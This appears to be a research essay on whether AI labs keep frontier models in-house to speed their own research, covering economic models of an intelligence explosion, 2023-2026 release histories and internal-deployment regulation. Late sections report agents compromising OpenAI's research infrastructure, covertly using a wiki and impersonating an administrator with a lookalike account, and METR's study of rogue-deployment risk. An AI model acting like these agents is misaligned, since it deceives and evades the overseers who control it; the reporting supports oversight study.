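- The estimates use the efficiency of training. The number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the efficiency of running a finished model, and nobody knows whether returns are similar there.
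- Labs were getting far more computing power in the same years. Some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help a lot at large scale and only a little at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would be lower than the record suggests.
- Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, which would make *r* higher.

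It's hard to say which direction these errors lean overall. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Later work mostly supports that possibility, but there isn't yet enough data to show that it would happen.

### The tasks that people still do

The calculation above assumes full automation, which no lab has. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption and separates two kinds of progress that *A* combines. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on the tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

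The number of researchers is treated separately from their ability because more copies of a mediocre researcher don't add up to a great one. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it does seem wrong for research where one good idea saves a year of work.

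If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest, people become the bottleneck. Even with unlimited computing for its agents, a lab can multiply its research output by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90% of them. The limit would be only about 2.2-fold if α were 26%, Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads. That figure measures something slightly different from α, so this estimate is very rough, but it shows how much a lab would gain by automating the next few kinds of task.

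In Tadepalli's calculation, progress can explode even if AI never does every task, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough. Efficiency and capability each have a return similar to *r*, and both must be above 1 for an explosion, because fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli ran simulations across the uncertainty, and 49% of them ended in an explosion.

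Surprisingly, efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. On these numbers, an explosion is more likely to be prevented by AI researchers not becoming cheap enough fast enough than by the tasks that models can't do, which doubters often point to. This result depends heavily on how Tadepalli measured capability. The measure was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. METR's tasks are software and research problems with a known human completion time. A lab can't hand over a task that its model fails half the time, and choosing a research direction isn't much like METR's tasks. The estimated capability return could easily be too high, in which case the tasks that models can't do matter more than the simulations suggest.

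### How long each round takes

Ord examines a different assumption, that improvements feed back continuously. Real feedback comes in rounds. A lab trains a model, uses it, collects the improvements and applies them to the next model. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for 1 + λ − β. The two versions pass 1 at the same point, and both happen to be about 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' figures.)

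Taken literally, Chan and colleagues' figures allow infinitely many doublings in about 19 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes something like this would really happen, and shows that it can't unless the time each generation takes falls rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, a lab can complete only finitely many by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Progress could still be faster than exponential if, for example, a lab doubled its software's efficiency in one generation, quadrupled it in the next and multiplied it by eight in the one after that.

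The problem appears well before progress becomes infinitely fast. At ten times today's pace, software quality doubles about every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months. Labs can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, and more efficient training could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either approach can go.

Generation time also limits what a lab gains from holding a model back. A lab that delays a release by three months gets one round of improvements ahead of everyone else if a round takes three months, and six if a round takes two weeks. A lab that mainly improves its models through post-training should therefore gain more from a short delay than one that trains each model from scratch.

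### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether models already help enough to make progress sustain itself. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, they estimate that doubling the efficiency of training algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. For progress to sustain itself, a model that scores 4.5 points higher would therefore have to double research effort. That works out to about 15% more effort per point, and one point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

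Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point a model scores has raised engineers' productivity by at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI saved engineers any time. Anthropic's staff later reported getting four times as much done with Claude, which works out to about 9% a point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, so the true figure is probably lower. They conclude that the loop in which models help build better models isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

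Small changes in the inputs can reverse this conclusion. If staff had really become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 17% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list, but don't use, an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the labs would already have passed it. The calculation is most useful for showing that labs should measure how much research speeds up from one model to the next.

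A loop can also weaken after a while. If a piece of code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which models quickly use up the gains in whatever they are good at improving, and progress is then limited by the rest. A lab in the middle of a spurt would have a good reason to keep its model for in-house work, but that reason could disappear within months.

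### If chips are the bottleneck

AI researchers, like human ones, also need chips to test their ideas. Field and colleagues found 11 transcripts that mentioned computing power as a constraint on automated research, more than twice as many as mentioned data. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of what research produces, adding labour alone gives only about a third of the return. Dividing the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by three would put *r* between 0.4 and 0.6, far below the threshold.

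That assumes a middle position on how well labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on wages, computing prices and staff numbers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if labs readily swap one input for the other, they will use a lot more computing per employee when staff become more expensive relative to chips.

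Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so a 1% rise in relative wages was associated with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. In that case, clever researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion would require only that *r* be above 1. When they counted the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then be almost useless without extra experiments, and progress could explode only if ideas got easier to find as researchers used them up. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

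The second way of counting makes more sense in principle, since a technique that works on a tiny model may fail on a huge one. But the data behind it are weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. Their estimate for large experiments then adjusts for training computing, which puts the same numbers on both sides of the equation and tends to push the answer towards zero. The assumed ratio may also be badly off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

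Even if a computing bottleneck limits how fast software can improve, the limit might be high enough to matter little to a lab. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case where labour and computing are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour could then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days.

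If the limit is much lower, chips become more valuable for research, because every experiment needs them, while another thousand AI researchers waiting for chips are worth very little. The lab then gains less from being the only one with the model and more from buying hardware. Sales help pay for that hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a fuller version of their calculation.

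## What have developers released, delayed and withheld?

If frontier labs value their best models mainly as research tools, they will probably use each new model in-house before releasing it and say little about it in the meantime. The delay before release should also lengthen as models get better at research. If the pressure to release is stronger, delays should stay short and launches frequent.

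Early in-house use is weak evidence that a lab is holding a model back for its own research, because a lab has to use a model to check that it works. A long gap between in-house use and release is better evidence, but only if nothing else explains the gap. For example, a lab that delays release for three months to build protections against hackers also gets three months of exclusive research use, even if that wasn't the reason for the delay.

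### The record since GPT-4

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that no date or reason is confirmed. It doesn't mean that the developer has kept it secret.

| Model | First known internal use | Release | Who got access | Stated reason for delay or limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers, and developers from a waiting list | Safety testing and improvement |
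| OpenAI's mathematics model | July 2025 or earlier | None when OpenAI announced it on 19 July 2025 | OpenAI only | Experimental research model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (limited) | Selected organisations, for defensive security work | Hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before 9 June 2026, start date unconfirmed | 9 June 2026, then offline from 12 June until access began to return on 1 July | The public (Fable 5), vetted partners (Mythos 5) | Misuse risk, then US export controls |
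| GPT-5.6 | Some weeks before 26 June 2026, start date unconfirmed | 26 June 2026 (limited), 9 July (public) | Trusted partners, then the public | US government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August 2026 in training runs, date of staff access unconfirmed | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations, then paying customers | Hacking ability |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unconfirmed | 28 October 2026 (limited) | Selected users at first | Unconfirmed |
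| Gemini 4 Neon | Unconfirmed | 18 November 2026 | The public | No known delay |
| Models behind the cryptography results | Before 30 November 2026 (Anthropic) and 5 December 2026 (both labs), start dates unconfirmed | None by 5 December 2026 | Their developers | Unconfirmed for the models |

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training. According to the model's system card (a report on its abilities and risks), the company spent that time testing and improving it. In November 2022, when it already had GPT-4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older, much weaker model. Models couldn't do much AI research at the time, so a long gap between training and release doesn't by itself show that a lab is saving a model for research.

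OpenAI talked openly about its mathematics model while withholding it. In July 2025 it announced that the model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5 came out less than three weeks later, so OpenAI's new flagship product wasn't its best model for mathematics. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to hide its lead, since it had announced the result.

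Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the only firm start date in the table for a recent model. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that an early version wouldn't damage the company's systems, a kind of review it had never done before. Staff then got wide access on 24 February, and selected organisations got the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in that period, but it did release Fable 5 on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Fable 5 was the first public model in the Mythos class, which Anthropic had initially considered too dangerous to release. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, with overlapping error ranges.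 The public therefore got roughly the same general ability 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, though with some uses blocked.

Google's gaps are harder to measure. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October, when only selected users had access. According to Willison, Google already listed a price for it when Neon came out three weeks later. This suggests that access was restricted only briefly, although a listed price doesn't prove that everyone could buy the model.

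The cryptography results are the clearest sign that labs currently have strong models they haven't released. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had been testing an unreleased model that found weaknesses in cryptography now protecting the internet. They are withholding the attack methods. The models may only be awaiting release, as Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Astra were in the weeks before their launches.

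### Fear of misuse

Misuse risk is the best-documented voluntary reason for delay. Anthropic wrote that it withheld Mythos Preview "largely due to" its cybersecurity skills. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic says the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave defenders access to it. Criminals could use such a model to find vulnerabilities too, so the stated reason is believable.

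Anthropic also wrote that its safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. Its leaders chose to, so they may have had other motives, which the word "largely" also allows for. Fable 5 costs less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview did, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). At its higher price, Mythos Preview may have been difficult to sell widely in any case, but Anthropic didn't give cost as its reason.

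In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi compares Anthropic's decision to OpenAI's in 2019, when it held back GPT-2 out of a general worry about what the model might do. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months later, after seeing little misuse of the smaller versions. Anthropic was worried about a specific ability, and Zvi thinks a public release would have caused chaos.

Withholding a dangerous model gains less time if a rival soon sells something similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was matching Mythos by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That may overstate GPT-5.5's ability, because in late June OpenAI described its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only as "competitive with" Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, though Sol needed a third as many tokens.

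Both labs now tend to release their models but restrict the dangerous capabilities. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the app passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Models at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), they need stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

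OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only certain partners got Astra's most advanced hacking functions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore responded to the highest danger rating it had ever given a model by limiting what most customers could do with Astra, rather than by withholding it from them.

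### Government orders and requests

The US government caused the two clearest delays of the summer. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by turning both models off for every customer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it, so its contents were known mainly from Anthropic's description. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. Anthropic said the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Read literally, that could include Anthropic's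 own foreign staff, in which case the order restricted research use as well as sales.

The end of the order is better documented. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Some organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner. According to Stratfor, Commerce cleared Anthropic on 26 June to give it to a small group that the government approved.

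On the same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 instead of a public launch. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI had shared the names of the first users with the government. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026).

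OpenAI got approval on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and launched the model publicly two days later, after a 13-day preview. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models that week, so OpenAI lost time in a crowded market because of the delay.

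OpenAI's public complaint is evidence that it was not happy to keep GPT-5.6 to itself. A lab that secretly wanted a longer delay could have quietly accepted the request and blamed Washington. OpenAI argued that the process kept good tools from the people who needed them, and it released the model within two weeks. But the complaint shows only that OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-5.6. It may have had a better model in training, since Astra was in training runs within weeks.

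The government also sometimes used informal influence. The White House intervened over access to Mythos without any specific legal authority to block it, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it would have risked a worse relationship with the administration. The narrow access to Mythos may therefore not have been entirely Anthropic's choice. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected that such restrictions undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

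### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, which delayed work on models that were not yet ready for release. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, which provides sealed-off software environments where agents can practise tasks. It later restored the service with many new restrictions.

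OpenAI reports that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing in its Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, and the rest stayed paused. Further restrictions on Astra began on 7 August.

OpenAI has documented the pause and the reason for it well, but it is the only source for either. The effect on Astra's launch date can only be inferred. The pause could have delayed the launch by two weeks or more if reinforcement learning was the slowest step, but the delay may have been much shorter if OpenAI would have spent those weeks on safety testing anyway.

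This delay is hard to explain as a way of gaining a research advantage, because the restrictions applied to OpenAI's own researchers. A company trying to get the most research out of Astra wouldn't have limited where its staff could run it. Anthropic's 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview is hard to explain this way for the same reason, though the delay was much shorter.

### Too few chips

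A shortage of computing power has affected the terms of access to models more than their release dates. Anthropic planned at launch to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to add it back, according to MacRumors. The export-control order took the model offline before this change took effect. OpenAI likewise planned to limit a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, to a small number of customers while it added capacity.

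These statements document a shortage, but not how much of it the labs' own research caused. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it divided its chips between Fable 5's customers and its own research in June, and from outside, a shortage can look the same as a preference for research.

### Research advantage

None of the labs in the table has said it delayed a model to get ahead in research. The evidence for this motive is indirect, but Anthropic came close to documenting it with Fable 5.

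Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. At first the safeguard was invisible to users. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison notes that Anthropic changed the policy after an outcry from researchers. By 11 June, Fable 5 was openly passing such requests to an Opus model.

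Anthropic's own researchers had no such limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes extensive internal use before the release and draws on a sample of 886 everyday sessions with a nearly final version. In one session, held in the weeks before the model went on sale, an interpretability researcher (someone who studies what happens inside a model) had Claude build tools for steering a model's behaviour, run the experiment and report the results.

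Anthropic says it added the safeguard because it worries about speeding up other developers who may not have equally good protections. This safety concern is consistent with its calls for slower progress. But the company's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and its system card lists the measures under the heading "competitive use safeguards". I think Anthropic was motivated by both safety and competition, but the documents don't show which motive was stronger.

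Whatever the motive, Anthropic sold its best model while keeping its best help with frontier AI development for itself. The release gap doesn't measure this, because Fable 5 was on sale for most uses on 9 June, but the gap never closed for building a frontier model. This restriction fits the research view much better than the dates alone do.

OpenAI's staff may also have had Astra well before its customers did. Willison noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents levelled off at around $150 to $165 a day, then rose steeply from late July, reaching about $600 by late August. His best guess is that the rise began when staff got access to Astra. If so, they used it for five or six weeks before the release, about as long as Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview to themselves.

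The guess is plausible but could easily be wrong. The figures use list prices, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise them even if researchers did no more work. GPT-5.6 had also just come out, and researchers may have been learning to run more agents at once. OpenAI was restricting its research systems in those weeks, which makes the guess less likely, although a company can pause a model's training and still let people use it.

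How much a lab benefits from such early access depends on how much the model helps. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it didn't think the model had sped up research very much. It had interviewed the people behind the model's gains and was confident that human researchers were responsible for them. Staff had reported several large contributions by Mythos Preview, but these "have not held up", according to system card passages quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*.

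If Anthropic believed this, it had less reason to withhold Mythos Preview for a research advantage than it would have with a later model. But a company with a secret advantage might say the same thing. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and thought the model likely couldn't "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But a lab can gain from six weeks of exclusive use without full automation, and Anthropic's staff were already reporting large gains in March, when nobody outside the company had Mythos Preview.

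### Do faster releases show self-improvement?

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, suggested a way for people outside the labs to detect self-improvement. If models help build models even a little, labs should release products and models faster over time. Mollick (2026) thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at any other lab.

Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) had made a version of the argument in February. It pointed out that OpenAI had released a much stronger version of Codex, its coding agent, less than two months after the previous one, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. At that rate, OpenAI could manage four major updates a year. If each update helped with the next, the interval might soon fall to a month.

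SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested Mollick's claim by counting major public models from the start of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. In the last four quarters, Anthropic released six models, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's rate had been flat until a burst of releases in the spring.

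This fits what Mollick described, but the numbers are tiny. Anthropic's releases tripled from about two models a year to six. If a lab released eight models over two years at random times and its underlying rate stayed the same, six or more would fall in the second year about 14% of the time. Two labs speeding up together is less likely to be chance, but SwiftAlerts was testing a pattern that Mollick had already noticed.

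The counts also depend on which models qualify and how versions are counted. SwiftAlerts lists no frontier model from Meta after April 2025, although Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. SwiftAlerts counts only publicly available models, so it omits Mythos Preview, even though that model was Anthropic's biggest jump in ability. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes and Gemini 4 in several versions, and someone could reasonably count each family as one release or several.

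Even a real increase in releases wouldn't show what caused it. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often could have the same effect. Competition alone could also raise the number of releases without speeding up research, because a lab that starts losing customers to a rival's new model can release an unfinished improvement now instead of saving it for a bigger launch.

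If Anthropic's releases roughly tripled while its progress, by METR's estimate, roughly doubled, then the average release added less progress than before. Both figures are rough and the periods don't match exactly, but some of the increase in releases probably came from dividing progress into smaller pieces.

A new training method could also speed up progress without models doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures, apparently when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Most of these measures were in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. Labs that adopted the method would have had more improvements to release.

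In June Anthropic also looked for signs of a compounding loop in its own results. Mythos Preview had jumped above the earlier trend. If that jump had started an acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the trend, but the gap was about the same. Anthropic concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate from a higher level. One extra model is weak evidence either way, and METR's autumn estimate used months of later data. But when Mollick was writing, ten days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had the fastest releases and didn't think its progress was compounding.

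The pattern across labs has also changed since then. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. By 18 November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Competition and ordinary product schedules explain these changes in pace better than self-improvement, which would have had to weaken at OpenAI just as its researchers' use of agents was rising steeply, and to take off at Google in a single autumn.

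For Mollick's argument, OpenAI's account of how Astra was trained is much better evidence than the model's release date. According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, which is recursive training by definition.

### Release frequency and the public's lag

A lab that releases models often may still have a better one that the public can't use. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every *T* weeks and releases each one *G* weeks after its staff start using it. The public is then *G*/*T* generations behind the staff on average.

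If a lab finishes a new model every 24 weeks and releases each one six weeks later, the public is a quarter of a generation behind, and most of the time the lab's best model is public. If the lab starts finishing a model every four weeks but still waits six weeks to release each one, the public is one and a half generations behind, and the lab always has at least one better model in-house. Its private lead, measured in generations, has grown even though it releases models six times as often.

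This means the research view does not depend on long gaps. If models do speed up research, a lab can keep a growing advantage while testing for the same few weeks it always has. Mollick's prediction of faster releases and the prediction that labs keep a private lead could then both come true. The monthly updates that Marginal Revolution imagined would lead to this unless testing also became shorter.

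### How far the record separates the two views

The dates so far fit the release view better. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner did and for 15 weeks before the public had a similar model. GPT-4 launched seven months after its training ended, and Astra's gap was probably shorter than that too. Labs released these models despite serious hacking risks, and OpenAI objected when the government slowed it down. The risks and the government's intervention would have given a lab good excuses to wait longer if it thought its best model was far more valuable in-house.

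The labs also said more than the research view predicts. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't making generally available. But it withheld the details of the research behind the model's gains and, "for competitive reasons", some of its measures of how much AI speeds up its work. The labs are much more willing to reveal how capable a model is than how they built it or what it does for their research.

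The record is weakest on the models that would matter most, because a model that a lab uses only for research and never mentions doesn't appear in any table. The known cases are therefore bound to make gaps look shorter than they are. The mathematics and cryptography models are known because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce what the models had done. Only one of the recent models has a firm start date, so nobody can say whether gaps are getting longer or shorter.

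A lab would provide clear evidence for the research view if it kept its best model in-house despite having working safeguards, government approval and enough chips to serve customers. No lab is known to have done this. The models behind the cryptography results may be the next test. If Anthropic follows the schedule it used for Mythos, the public should have a model of similar general ability by about mid-March 2027, 15 weeks after the lattice papers. A longer wait wouldn't prove that Anthropic was saving the model for research, because it could also be withholding a model that can break encryption to prevent misuse.

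## What can people outside the labs find out?

Once a lab puts a model on sale, the lab no longer controls what other people learn about the model. Customers complain, researchers and rivals run tests, and journalists write up the results. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only in-house produces none of these signals. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them about it.

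Stix and colleagues made the original argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). They worried that a lab might use a model with the wrong goals for AI research, and that a few people with private access to very capable systems could gain power without anyone outside noticing. They proposed remedies including regular reporting and outside evaluation.

Outsiders can test how skilled a public model is, but those tests don't show what a similar model does inside the lab. According to Kwon and Casper, labs often internally use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

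Outsiders may also misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. But both figures fall inside METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the internal models strengthen the case for a speed-up more than they change the estimate of its size.

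Internal use leaves a trace when something goes wrong. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. In late May 2026, they began making some edits under an administrator's name. They also created an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's by replacing one letter with a Cyrillic one. The public heard about this only in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months.

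### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have passed rules that at least partly cover internal use. The table gives their main requirements, mostly as Kwon and Casper summarised them in January 2026.

| Law | Dates | What it requires for internal use | Incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, submit confidential summaries every quarter and review their safety framework every year | Within 15 days |
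| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Quarterly summaries and a yearly review, as in California, plus registration of the developer | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Code published 10 July 2025, obligations in effect since 2 August 2025 | A general safety and security framework covers internal systems. A detailed report on a model falls due when the developer puts it on the market | Serious incidents at any point in the model's life |

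Some duties under the two state laws depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a term neither law defines. The company summarises its own assessment, the regulator doesn't get the underlying test data, and no independent party checks the summary. New York will at least know which developers its law covers, because they have to register, but registration doesn't reveal which models they use. Unlike New York, California protects some employees who report problems.

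Neither state specifies which changes to a model require a new report before the next quarterly one. Internal models can change continuously, since no customer needs a stable version. A risk assessment can therefore go out of date quickly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's staff got wide access to the much stronger Mythos Preview on 24 February.

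The EU rules are harder to interpret. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, but an agent that does only AI research might qualify, and that use matters most for recursive training.

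The EU code comes closest to requiring labs to disclose recursive training. A model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). But the report isn't due until the model goes on the market. A lab could use a model to build two successors before it had to describe this, and for a model it never put on the market, it might only have to provide the general framework.

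The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let regulators demand code, data and even model weights. Under the version introduced in September 2025, however, regulators could enforce it only after a company released a system to outsiders, and they would need to know which company to ask.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which indicators a company must report. A lab can therefore obey all of them without telling a regulator how much of its research is done by AI models.

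### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The US government has also made voluntary arrangements with the labs. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Because the access is tied to a release, the framework does little about models that a lab has no plans to release. The public doesn't learn much from it either. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

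The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September, could bring outside scrutiny to how labs use their models internally. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors don't have to wait for a model's release. But the minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Outsiders will benefit only if the auditors can see how the labs use their models and publish something about it.

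### METR's assessment of four companies

Accounts of how labs work towards self-improving AI are scarce. In October 2026, a TIME article, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), called one "a rare look". METR published the broadest outside assessment of internal models, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

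Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

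METR wanted to know whether agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents had the means to do this, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would leave them an opportunity. METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly met all three conditions for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

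The companies also described how widely they used AI. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it used AI in "practically all parts of the company", with agents that run code helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. The statement confirms that recursive training is routine there, but it doesn't show how much of the work the agents do.

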